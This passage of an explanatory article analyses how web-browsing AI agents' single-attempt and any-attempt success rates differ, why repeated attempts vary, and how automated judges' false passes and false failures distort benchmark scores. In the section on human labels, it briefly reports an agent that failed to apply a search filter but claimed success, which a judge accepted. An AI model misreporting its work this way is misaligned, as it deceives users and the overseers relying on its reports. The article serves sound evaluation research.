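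Two measurements are enough to estimate the two parameters. For MolmoWeb-8B, pass@1 and pass@2 give α of about 0.48 and β of about 0.89. The formula then predicts a pass@3 of 55.9% and a pass@4 of 60.8%, compared with measured values of 55.8% and 60.5%. The same method works for Weblica-8B, predicting its pass@8 to within one percentage point.

| Number of attempts, k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
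| MolmoWeb-8B, measured | 35.3% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% | – | – |
| MolmoWeb-8B, beta fit | fitted | fitted | 55.9% | 60.8% | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| Weblica-8B, measured | 39.2% | 50.3% | – | 60.5% | 68.8% | – |
| Weblica-8B, beta fit | fitted | fitted | 56.2% | 60.1% | 68.2% | 70.5% |

When both parameters are below 1, the distribution's density is highest at its two ends. For MolmoWeb-8B, it puts about 22% of tasks at a p below 5%, including about 10% below 1%. It puts only about 7% above 90%. The remaining 70% or so have a p between 5% and 90%, where an agent will often succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

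The curve can also be used to calculate how often every attempt succeeds. The probability that two attempts both succeed, or pass^2, equals the sum of their separate success probabilities minus the probability that at least one succeeds. For MolmoWeb-8B on Online-Mind2Web, this is 35.3 + 35.3 − 48.5, or 22.1%. Extending the rule to four attempts gives a pass^4 of about 13%, which the beta distribution also predicts. On WebVoyager, pass^4 is about 55%. A user who needed all four attempts to succeed could therefore rely on MolmoWeb-8B for about one Online-Mind2Web task in eight, even though it completes about three in five at least once in four attempts.

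### Why four attempts can't show where the curve ends

A beta distribution gives no task a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted pass@k keeps rising towards 100%. It rises slowly, reaching 74% after ten attempts and about 91% after a hundred. That prediction comes from the choice of distribution, and no one has measured MolmoWeb-8B over that many attempts.

In an alternative version, MolmoWeb-8B can never complete 10% of the tasks, and its success rates on the rest follow a beta distribution. Fitted to the same two measurements, this version predicts a pass@3 of 55.7% and a pass@4 of 60.4%. It matches the data at least as well as the version with no impossible tasks. The two differ by less than half a point at four attempts, which is much too small a difference to detect with 300 tasks, and they are still close after ten attempts, at 72% and 74%. With unlimited attempts, however,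 the version with no impossible tasks would approach 100%, while the other could never exceed 90%.

Going from four attempts to eight added 8.3 points to Weblica-8B's any-attempt success on Online-Mind2Web and 8.1 points to the untrained Qwen model's, so neither curve had levelled off. The measured values after eight attempts were slightly above the beta predictions, so these agents show no sign yet of a large group of tasks they cannot do. Such a group could still exist among the 31% of tasks that Weblica-8B failed in all eight attempts.

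The difference between a 1% success rate per attempt and a rate of zero hardly matters to someone who wants a flight booked. It matters more for deciding whether an agent lacks a skill. An agent that rarely succeeds may need an unlikely accident to finish, or it may have a workable method that it seldom tries. The shape of a pass@k curve can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The "any agent" figure pools different agents

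The Princeton project's *Online-Mind2Web* page includes a grid of tasks and agents and a figure for "any agent" performance, in which a task counts as solved if at least one agent on the leaderboard completed it. The page presents this figure as a guide to saturation, the point at which a benchmark is too easy to separate good agents from better ones.

This measure resembles pass@any, but the attempts come from 22 combinations of model and scaffold, with single-run scores between 18.3% and 42.3%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper explains that the project favoured breadth, with 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. Because each agent attempted each task only once, a task that GPT-5 failed and Claude completed could reflect either a lasting difference between them or chance.

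The pooled figure sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what one agent would achieve with repeated attempts. It can be higher than any one agent's pass@any. If one agent always completes only half the tasks and another always completes only the other half, "any agent" performance is 100%, but each agent's pass@any stays at 50% no matter how often it runs. The pooled figure can also be lower, because an agent that runs 22 times may complete tasks that 22 different agents each failed in a single attempt.

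In nekuda's WindTunnel results, one agent succeeded where others failed every time. The GPT and Claude agents that work from screenshots each failed all six attempts at two simple questions about an appointment-booking site: which services the studio offers, and which of them is free. An agent that reads the page's accessibility tree answered both correctly in all six attempts. Pooling the agents would count both questions as solved, but the results give no reason to expect the screenshot agents to succeed on a seventh attempt. They suggest that the obstacle was how these agents saw the page.

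Repeating the runs would show how much of the "any agent" figure comes from chance and how much from differences between agents. The 22 runs cost about $9,900 by the page's figures, so four more runs of each would cost about $40,000, or less once the project corrects its overstated costs. The project's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses repeated runs, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers.

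## Why does an agent fail a task it has already completed?

The gap between single-attempt and any-attempt success comes entirely from tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so explaining it means finding what changes between attempts at the same task. Many causes of failure don't change. Of the 100 live-website tasks in *WebFovea* (2026), 16 used sites that the team could not reach from its network, and 13 had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition. An agent will fail most such tasks however often it tries. A judge can also change its verdict on an identical attempt, but the causes below change the attempt itself.

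### Random sampling in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

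Suppose a model on KBB's filter page has an 85% chance of typing 2004 as the first year and a 15% chance of moving on without changing that field. The agent will then search the wrong years in about one in seven attempts, even if the page is identical every time.

One different word can also affect everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier text and actions before choosing the next action. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how early two attempts at the same task first differ, using the coding tests in which an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. Those tests included 60,000 attempts across three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of the tokens, and for a model called DeepSWE-preview, it typically came at the fifth token.

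This shows that the wording differs early, but not that early differences decide the outcome. The comparison doesn't separate pairs of attempts with opposite outcomes from pairs with the same outcome, and two attempts can describe the same plan in different words.

### Variation at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, a model often responds differently to identical input. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. That order can change with the hardware and with how a server groups the requests it is processing. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. On Uniqlo's results page, for example, clicking a colour filter and scrolling down might be almost equally probable, so the agent might do one on its first attempt and the other on its second.

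In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between attempts but did not prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, this difference typically appeared at token 56 instead of token 5. Scores also still varied. Under one of the scaffolds, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% over ten runs. The study's largest gain from extra attempts was also at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 completed 24.9 percentage points more tasks in five attempts than in one.

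In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Two attempts at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then diverged. In the first, the model planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in a single file, and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched a whole directory, and succeeded.

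*WatchPoint* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that write web software. When the same model was run twice at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

### Changes in the website

A live website can change between attempts. Apart from CAPTCHAs and regional layouts, an agent may find that a blazer has sold out in size M or that a pop-up covers the filter menu. Some sites also run A/B tests, which show different visitors different layouts to see which works better. *WebFactory* (2026) checked every task by hand within 24 hours before testing its agent, to rule out sold-out items and redesigned pages. Such a check can't catch a pop-up or CAPTCHA that appears on only some attempts.

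*WAREX* (2025) added faults to existing benchmarks. Network and server errors substantially reduced success on all of them. Slow page code also caused failures, but the delay required depended on the software controlling the browser. Delays of more than five seconds hurt agents on WebArena, while agents on WebVoyager tolerated up to 30 seconds. These tests measure how much harm faults do, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

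Site changes seem to be only part of the explanation, because results also vary between runs on private copies of websites. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran three models three times each on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. They repeated any attempt that they found had failed because of a network problem or browser crash. With a plain scaffold, results still differed between runs on 12% of tasks for Gemini 3 Flash, 16% for Qwen3.6-27B and 19% for GPT-5.4-mini.

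*PersonaTrail* (2026) attributes most of the variation in its results to the live web. Its agents ran three times at temperature 0, and their overall scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. Because temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output, this design can't separate changes in the websites from changes in the model's responses. Overall scores can also stay steady while results on individual tasks change, as happened with GPT-5 mini on ComponentBench.

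### Ambiguous instructions and different plans

In one browser task from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, the agent must find community discussions on the flight-tracking site FlightAware and open the one with the most replies. The instruction doesn't specify whether to compare discussions in one section or across the whole forum, but the benchmark accepts only the most-answered discussion on the site. An agent that interprets the request differently each time will get mixed results, while one that always looks in one section may fail every time. Ambiguity therefore lowers the score but doesn't necessarily create a gap between single-attempt and any-attempt success.

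An agent can also choose different plans on different attempts, even when the request is clear. To find the cheapest weekend flight in June, it could open a calendar that shows prices for the whole month or search for each weekend separately. Both plans can work, but the second takes more steps and is more likely to reach the step limit. Random sampling often determines which plan the agent starts with, so variation from sampling and variation from planning overlap. The distinction still matters because an agent that always chose the calendar would succeed more often, even if its individual clicks were no more accurate.

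### How much does each source matter?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used OSWorld to test the effects of randomness, ambiguity and planning separately. Over ten attempts, an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once but about 36% every time. In the main experiments, they ran each agent three times on each of 361 tasks, changed one condition, and ran it three more times.

The comparison between conditions used paired tests, which match each task's results before and after the change, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. McNemar's test uses two counts: b, the number of tasks that an agent newly completes in all three runs, and c, the number that it no longer completes in all three. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which is large when most changes go in one direction. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so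 it also counts an improvement from one success to two.

| Change | Model | Average success | Success in all three runs | b − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% | −20 |
| Temperature 0 | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% | +20 |
| Temperature 0 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% | +19 |
| Different desktop appearance | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% | −10 |
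| Different desktop appearance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% | −20 |
| Different desktop appearance | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% | −1 |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | +48 |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | +22 |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | +9 |
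| Plans from earlier runs | GPT-5 | 68.1% → 72.5% | 57.6% → 65.1% | +27 |
| Plans from earlier runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 73.0% | 67.3% → 66.2% | −4 |
| Plans from earlier runs | Kimi K2.5 | 55.5% → 56.3% | 38.2% → 42.4% | +15 |

In this table, only the net changes of 19 tasks or more are statistically significant on McNemar's test. The planning tests start from the clearer instructions and show the result after the team drew up a plan from earlier runs and revised it once.

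Temperature 0 helped two models and hurt one. The team also used software that keeps the arithmetic the same regardless of how the server groups requests, yet all three models still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in another. The models therefore probably received different screens from run to run, for example because a window opened a moment later. Changes in appearance, such as a new wallpaper, a larger cursor or a dock on another side of the screen, significantly hurt only Claude. This test may understate the effect, because one of the three runs in the changed condition used the original desktop.

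Clearer instructions gave the largest gains, but some of those gains came from correcting faulty tasks. GPT-5 rewrote the instructions after reading the code that checks the results. One task originally asked for five addresses, but the checking code accepted exactly three, so an agent that followed the instruction failed. When the new version asked for three, agents went from no successes to three out of three. Because they had failed every attempt before, the correction raised the score without reducing variation between attempts.

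The difference between average success and success in all three runs measures inconsistency better. With clearer instructions, this difference fell from 12.2 to 10.5 points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, but rose from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain more of these agents' failures than of their inconsistency.

When the agents followed plans based on earlier runs, the difference fell to 7.4 points for GPT-5 and 13.9 for Kimi, but rose to 6.8 for Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that varying strategies are a major cause of unreliability. Their evidence is mixed, partly because the plans contained advice drawn from runs already marked as successes or failures. The agents may have improved because they had better information, not because they followed the same plan each time.

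A separate test comes closer to isolating the choice of plan. The three smaller models each wrote a plan from the first screenshot and reused it in every run at temperature 0. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in all three runs on 21.9% of tasks, OpenCUA on 18.8% and UI-TARS-1.5 on 16.9%. Only OpenCUA clearly improved on its original score, and temperature 0 alone had already produced most of that improvement. A fixed plan doesn't help much if the plan is poor or the agent carries it out unreliably.

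### Does drifting from the usual path cause failure?

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which random choices gradually lead an agent away from the tools that successful attempts normally use. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each made three attempts at 108 tasks involving software such as calendars, file systems and online shops. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time, and 515 had mixed results.

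For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful attempts by models from other families. Lee then scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by dividing the number of tools it shared with the list by the number that appeared in either. Among the 488 combinations of model and task that had both successful and failed attempts and enough data, successful attempts scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones. The difference remained after Lee adjusted for the length of the attempt and for tools that were obvious choices for the task.

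Comparing a model with itself on the same task rules out differences in the model's ability and the task's difficulty as explanations for why one attempt succeeds and another fails. Lee argues that the comparison also supports a causal claim about tool choice, because the random draws that separate one attempt from another have nothing to do with whether the attempt will succeed. But those draws affect everything the agent does, including what it types and how it reads a page, so something other than the choice of tools could be causing the failures.

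Suppose an agent mistypes a year on KBB, gets no results, and then tries the site's search box and several unrelated menus. Its actions will differ from those of a successful attempt, but the typing error came first. Lee recorded which tools the agents used but not what they entered, so such an error would go unnoticed until the agent changed tools. Failure can also lower the score directly, because an agent that gives up before saving a file never uses the save tool.

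The timing fits both explanations. Successful and failed attempts had similar scores through the first half of the run and diverged clearly only near the end. After an unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, but an agent trying to recover from an earlier mistake would produce the same pattern. Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured difference between runs could cause both the unusual tool use and the failure.

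Lee also estimates that restarting the one-third of attempts that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. No one restarted any attempts to test this. The estimate assumes that a restarted attempt would use tools as a successful one does, and that doing so would cause success. Across all the mixed combinations, about 49% of attempts succeeded, so an ordinary restart might provide only about half of the estimated gain. An experiment could test the causal assumption by steering randomly chosen attempts back to the usual tools.

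### How small errors add up over many steps

Browser tasks often take many steps, so one slow page or wrong click can decide the outcome. If an agent gets each step right with probability s, and all n steps have to be right, it completes the task with probability s^n. At 99% per step over 70 steps, that is about 49.5%. Five independent attempts would include at least one success 96.7% of the time, which leaves a gap of about 47 points between single-attempt and any-attempt success on this task. Raising the agent's accuracy to 99.5% per step would raise single-attempt success to about 70%.

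This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose instead that 69 steps always succeed and one step, such as setting a difficult date picker, succeeds 30% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent completes the task 30% of the time instead of 49%. Repeated attempts would differ mainly at the date picker, and improving the other steps would not help.

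The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 attempts at coding, terminal and science tasks. Where they had labels for every step, the next step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step. When mistakes cluster like this, the same number of them spoils fewer attempts. Suppose 100 attempts of 70 steps each contain 70 wrong steps in total. If the mistakes are independent, about 51 attempts will contain at least one, but if they come in runs of seven, at most ten will.

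Finally, the calculation counts every attempt with a mistake as a failure, but agents sometimes recover, as Operator did when it changed the blazer from blue to black. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the attempts that contained a mistake. If that rate applied to the 70-step task, the agent would succeed in the 49% of attempts without a mistake and in 30.5% of the rest, or about 65% overall.

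Recovery matters even more if an agent gets a new chance to recover at every step. Suppose it goes wrong with probability e = 1% per step and, once off track, returns with probability r = 10% per step. Over a long task, its chance of being on track settles at r / (r + e), or about 91%, whereas without recovery it would fall towards zero. This model leaves out mistakes that can't be undone, such as placing an order, and the steps lost on detours.

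Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed attempts by teams of agents, many of them at tasks that required web research. The original error typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the attempts, something the agents saw or wrote before the end contradicted the error, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. The results show that an error can exist long before its effects are visible, which fits the alternative explanation of Lee's results.

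On websites, an uncorrected mistake can also lead to others. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that keep using an element's number after the page has changed, or add more text to a search query that is already wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about a third of failures on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resemble this repetition, although judging which steps are mistakes is partly subjective.

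### Why removing randomness is no cure

Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tokens for MolmoWeb on WebVoyager. Greedy decoding completed 61.4% of tasks. At a temperature of 0.7, sampling from the 20 most likely tokens completed 67.4%, and sampling from the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 80% completed 68.5%. All three scores are below the final agent's 78.2%, apparently because the comparison used an earlier version of the agent and a limit of 30 steps.

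Greedy runs sometimes got stuck, clicking the same place or scrolling again after earlier tries had failed. If a click has no effect, the next screenshot looks almost the same, so the most likely action is often to click again. Sampling can pick a different action. If an agent has a 20% chance of doing so at each step, the chance that it is still repeating itself after ten steps is 11%.

Other web agents also repeat actions often. In *StressWeb* (2026), 58.4% of attempts on undisturbed pages contained identical actions in a row, and the share was higher under all six types of disturbance tested. Some repetition is harmless, since reading a long page may require scrolling twice, but one attempt repeated the same action 54 times on an undisturbed page.

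The effect of removing randomness depends on the model. In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests, setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% under one scaffold, while Devstral-2's barely changed. *OpenWebRL* used a temperature of 0.6 for its main web evaluations, citing an earlier finding that sampling works better for web agents.

If an agent and a website were both completely deterministic, every attempt at a task would be identical, so there would be no gap between single-attempt and any-attempt success. This determinism would help on tasks where the agent's most likely actions lead to success, but if those actions led to a loop, the agent would fail every time and running it again would no longer help.

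## How much of the gap can come from judging errors?

An agent that behaved identically on every attempt could still get mixed results if the judge's verdicts varied. The judge can count a failed attempt as a success (a false pass) or a successful attempt as a failure (a false failure). Either mistake can widen the gap between single-attempt and any-attempt success.

### Why extra attempts magnify false passes

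Suppose an agent can never complete a certain task, and the judge passes a failed attempt with probability f. If the judge's mistakes are independent, k attempts will include at least one false pass with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. At a false-pass rate of 5%, the task will appear solved 18.5% of the time after four attempts and 40% of the time after ten.

| False-pass rate, f | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
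|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 40% |
| 8% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 57% |
| 22% | 22% | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 99% |

Most tasks are possible, so their passes can include both real and false ones. An attempt passes with probability p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f, where p is the chance that the agent completes the task, f is the false-pass rate, and g is the false-failure rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses this formula to study imperfect checks. If f is 5% and g is zero, about 3% of passes are false on a task the agent completes 60% of the time, compared with almost half on a task it completes 5% of the time.

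Extra attempts mostly add passes on harder tasks, because the agent has usually passed the easier ones already, and passes on harder tasks are more likely to be false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that false passes became more common as code-writing models made more attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern for mathematics problems, where a model's first pass is more likely to be false if it comes after many attempts.

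False failures mainly distort scores on tasks the agent completes reliably. If the agent always succeeds but the judge marks one success in ten as a failure, pass^5, the chance that all five attempts pass, is measured at 59% instead of 100%. Measured pass@1 drops to 90% while pass@5 stays near 100%, so judging errors alone create a 10-point gap.

These calculations change if the judge repeats its mistakes on the same task. A judge that misreads a task's instructions may pass every wrong attempt at that task. The task then counts as a full success in pass@1, pass@any and pass^k, so all three scores are too high but the gap is unaffected. An average false-pass rate of 5% could mean a 5% chance on each attempt at every task, or a guaranteed false pass on every attempt at one task in twenty. An agent that never succeeds would have a pass@10 of 40% in the first case and 5% in the second.

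### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

WebJudge, the automatic judge for Online-Mind2Web, works in three steps. A language model first lists the key points of the task. For the KBB search, these would be used cars, Mercedes-Benz, model years 2004 to 2012, and the highest price first. The model then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a set threshold. Finally, it judges success or failure from the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, without seeing the agent's final message.

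Xue and colleagues selected screenshots because earlier judges had judged long attempts poorly. Some looked only at the last screen and missed filters set earlier. The WebVoyager judge read every screenshot and became less accurate as the number of screenshots grew. Averaged over six agents, WebJudge agreed with human verdicts 83.6% of the time with GPT-4o and 85.7% with the reasoning model o4-mini. A version with a small model trained to pick the screenshots reached 87.0%.

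The agreement rate counts false passes and false failures together, but Xue and colleagues' results let us separate them. On Operator's attempts, the o4-mini version of the judge disagreed with people 16.3% of the time, and its pass rate was 3 percentage points lower than theirs. False passes therefore made up about 6.7% of all attempts and false failures about 9.7%. People judged 38.7% of the attempts to be failures, so the judge wrongly passed about 17% of those failures.

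The same calculation for all six agents gives false-pass rates of 5% to 17% and false-failure rates of 16% to 31%. With GPT-4o, the judge was more lenient, passing 14% to 37% of failures and failing 6% to 16% of successes. The change of model moved average agreement by only two points but greatly increased false passes, the errors that matter most for any-attempt scores.

### What human labels show about judges

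*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 model judges against the labels of six experts on 1,302 web-agent attempts from five benchmarks, including WebArena. The main measure was precision, the share of the attempts a judge passed that had really succeeded. No judge exceeded 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed had failed.

The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures. About 27% of all attempts had succeeded, and the judge caught 83.1% of those, which implies that it passed roughly 14% of the failures. WebJudge with o4-mini later reached a precision of 82.0% on the same benchmark.

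Many of the false passes happened because the judge trusted the agent's own account. In one task on business software, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed each time, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the attempt. In another task, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge recorded a purchase.

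Scripts that check for a fixed answer had higher precision (83.8%) but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One WebArena question asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent correctly answered "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence, but the script marked this wrong because it accepted only the park's name. An agent that sometimes gives the bare name and sometimes a full sentence would get mixed results even if it was right every time.

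Such failures can also change rankings. On WebArena, the Qwen2.5-VL agent outscored the GPT-4o agent 29.5% to 25.6% when scripts graded them, but trailed it 33.3% to 42.3% when experts did. Measuring the gap with scripts rather than a model judge therefore lowers the risk of false passes, but not of false failures.

More recent human labels suggest that the model judges used on popular web benchmarks can be very lenient. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on attempts by Fara-7B, Microsoft's small browser agent. In-house annotators labelled 140 attempts at WebTailBench tasks, and annotators working for Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers, labelled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks.

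| Judge and its model | False passes, WebTailBench | False passes, Online-Mind2Web | False failures, WebTailBench | False failures, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

Switching WebJudge to GPT-5.2, a stronger model, cut its false passes but roughly doubled its false failures. The Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues' own judge, writes a list of criteria before seeing the attempt, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and checks the agent's claims against those screenshots. It rarely passes a failed attempt but still rejects about three in ten successful ones, so pass^k measured with it would be too low.

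WebJudge's false-pass rate of 40% on Online-Mind2Web is much higher than the 5% to 17% that Xue and colleagues' results imply for the same benchmark. Differences in labeling probably explain part of this. Rosset and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the agent's final answer contains an invented fact, which WebJudge can't detect because it doesn't read the answer. Annotators also finalized the Browserbase labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, which led them to change 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure.

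Those changes may well have been correct. One annotator had passed a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 because the filters were right, then noticed a cheaper car in the results. But the procedure may also have favoured the Universal Verifier. Human verdicts are uncertain too. Two annotators agreed on about 80% of the attempts before seeing the verifier's reasoning, and when Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful, they disputed eight of those labels.

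### How much of MolmoWeb-8B's gap could be false passes?

Gupta and colleagues used WebJudge with o4-mini to score MolmoWeb-8B on Online-Mind2Web, and their results limit how often the judge could have passed failed attempts by mistake. After three attempts, 44.2% of tasks had no pass, and after four, 39.5% had none. A task with three failures therefore had about an 11% chance of passing on the fourth attempt. If the judge passed each failed attempt independently with the same probability f, this chance would be at least f, so f can't be much above 11%.

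The average false-pass rate can be above the limit only if the false passes cluster on certain tasks, where they add less to the gap. Sampling error makes the limit approximate, but a rate of 22% or 40% spread evenly over all tasks doesn't fit the results.

If the judge never rejects a real success, a task is recorded without a pass after k attempts only when the agent fails all k and the judge recognises every failure. If the judge wrongly passes each failed attempt independently with probability f, the true share of tasks without a pass is the measured share divided by (1 − f)^k.

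| Assumed false-pass rate | Single attempt | At least once in 4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (as measured) | 35.3% | 60.5% | 25.2 |
| 5% | 31.9% | 51.5% | 19.6 |
| 10% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 11.7 |

Four agents in Xue and colleagues' study scored about 30%, close to MolmoWeb-8B's score. The o4-mini judge's false-pass rate for these agents was between about 5% and 10%. If its rate for MolmoWeb-8B was similar and its mistakes were independent, false passes would account for between a fifth and a little over half of the gap. Some of the judge's mistakes probably recur on the same tasks, which would reduce that share. False failures would also widen the gap on tasks that MolmoWeb-8B completes reliably.

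Judging errors are unlikely to explain every gap, since nekuda's WindTunnel test, which is checked by script, also produced mixed results. The gaps in that test were only 4 and 8 points, though, so they don't show that a 25-point gap would remain with a better judge.

### Eleven judges and one set of attempts

Browser Use tested the judge's effect on scores by giving the same 104 finished attempts to 11 judges that differed only in their underlying model. Zunic reports that the strictest judge passed 62.5% of the attempts and the most lenient passed 83.7%. The judges unanimously passed 48 attempts, unanimously failed 9, and disagreed on the other 47. The attempts came from the company's five-run test of GPT-5.5, so the any-attempt score of 98.1% in that test depends on the judge as well as the agent.

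In one disputed task, the agent had to open a recommended Space, a page in an online community, and report how many followers one of its top contributors had. The list of recommended Spaces required a login, so the agent chose a public Space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Given the same evidence, five judges passed it and six failed it because they disagreed on whether the substitute was acceptable.

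Taking the most favourable verdict from several judges raises the score, as taking the best of several attempts does. For the same agent behaviour, the score would be 91% if a task counted as solved when at least one of the 11 judges passed it, and 46% if all 11 had to pass it.

A single judge can also be inconsistent. Browser Use ran one judge four times on the same attempts, changing a setting that should have made no difference, and the pass rate varied by 20 points. When the same judge estimated the percentage of each task completed, the average varied by only half a point. With a pass mark, a small change in judgment near the threshold can change the result for the whole task.

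The company now runs its judge three times and takes the median score, but Zunic notes that this makes the judge consistent without making it correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also warns that repeated verdicts on one attempt are not independent. If a judge misinterprets the task, the median of three verdicts will usually be wrong too.

### Judges that inspect more than screenshots

A screenshot can show an edited form without showing whether the agent saved it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that gathers further evidence after the attempt has ended by opening files, querying databases and examining the screen. They compared it with a simpler judge, a model that read the recorded attempt once. On phone, desktop and scientific software, the simpler judge passed 15% to 28% of attempts that had failed the benchmarks' own checks, and the new one passed 5% to 14%.

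VeriCUA was right 82.7% of the time on recordings of WebArena attempts, where it could no longer inspect the system. Three other judges were right 75.4% to 81.3% of the time, so most of VeriCUA's advantage seems to depend on access to the system. VeriCUA can also decline to give a verdict when the evidence is insufficient, and Sun and colleagues count these cases as failures. That keeps false passes low but would make a reliable agent look less consistent.

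Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, gave judges direct access to the data behind copies of four web services, including Slack and Box. In their main test of changed starting conditions, DeepSeek models acting as judges passed about 2% to 5% of failures. The researchers created those failures by changing specific details, so the rate may differ for failures that agents produce naturally. Even at 5%, an impossible task attempted four times would appear solved at least once in about one case out of five.

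Testers don't have this access on live websites, so the evidence for a gap measured there is usually weaker than for one measured on copied sites.

### Impossible tasks, removed tasks and retries

Tasks that no agent can complete lower pass@1 and pass@4 by the same proportion. If 20 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were impossible for MolmoWeb-8B, removing them would raise its pass@1 from 35.3% to 37.8% and its pass@4 from 60.5% to 64.8%. The gap would grow from 25.2 to 27.0 points, though the agent would be no less consistent. If the judge had falsely passed some attempts at those tasks, removing them would also remove any gap those false passes had created.

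A disputed reference answer can produce mixed results, just as an ambiguous instruction can. In *WebFovea*, for example, some answers measured global warming potential over 20 years and others over 100, so an agent that switched between the two would appear unreliable.

Testers also remove different tasks from the same benchmark. Skyvern (2025), a company that makes browser agents, removed eight of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, including one that asked for the release date of a headset already on sale. Zunic announced a Browser Use score on 586 tasks. Gupta and colleagues used the set from *Fara-7B* (2025), whose developers had filtered and updated the tasks. Akkil and colleagues say such differences make agents harder to compare.

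The reason for removing tasks matters as much as how many are removed. Removing every task that an agent failed on all attempts would raise its any-attempt success to 100%, however poor the agent. Removing tasks because their websites have closed is different, because that reason doesn't depend on how the agent performed.

Retries after technical faults can narrow or widen the gap. Suppose a website fails to load one time in five, and an agent completes a task 90% of the time when the site loads. Without retries, pass@1 is 72% and pass@4 is about 99%, a gap of 27 points. With up to ten retries, as Gupta and colleagues allowed, pass@1 rises to 90% and the gap falls to 10 points. If the agent completes the task only 20% of the time when the site loads, retries raise pass@1 from 16% to 20% and pass@4 from 50% to 59%, so the gap widens from 34 to 39 points.

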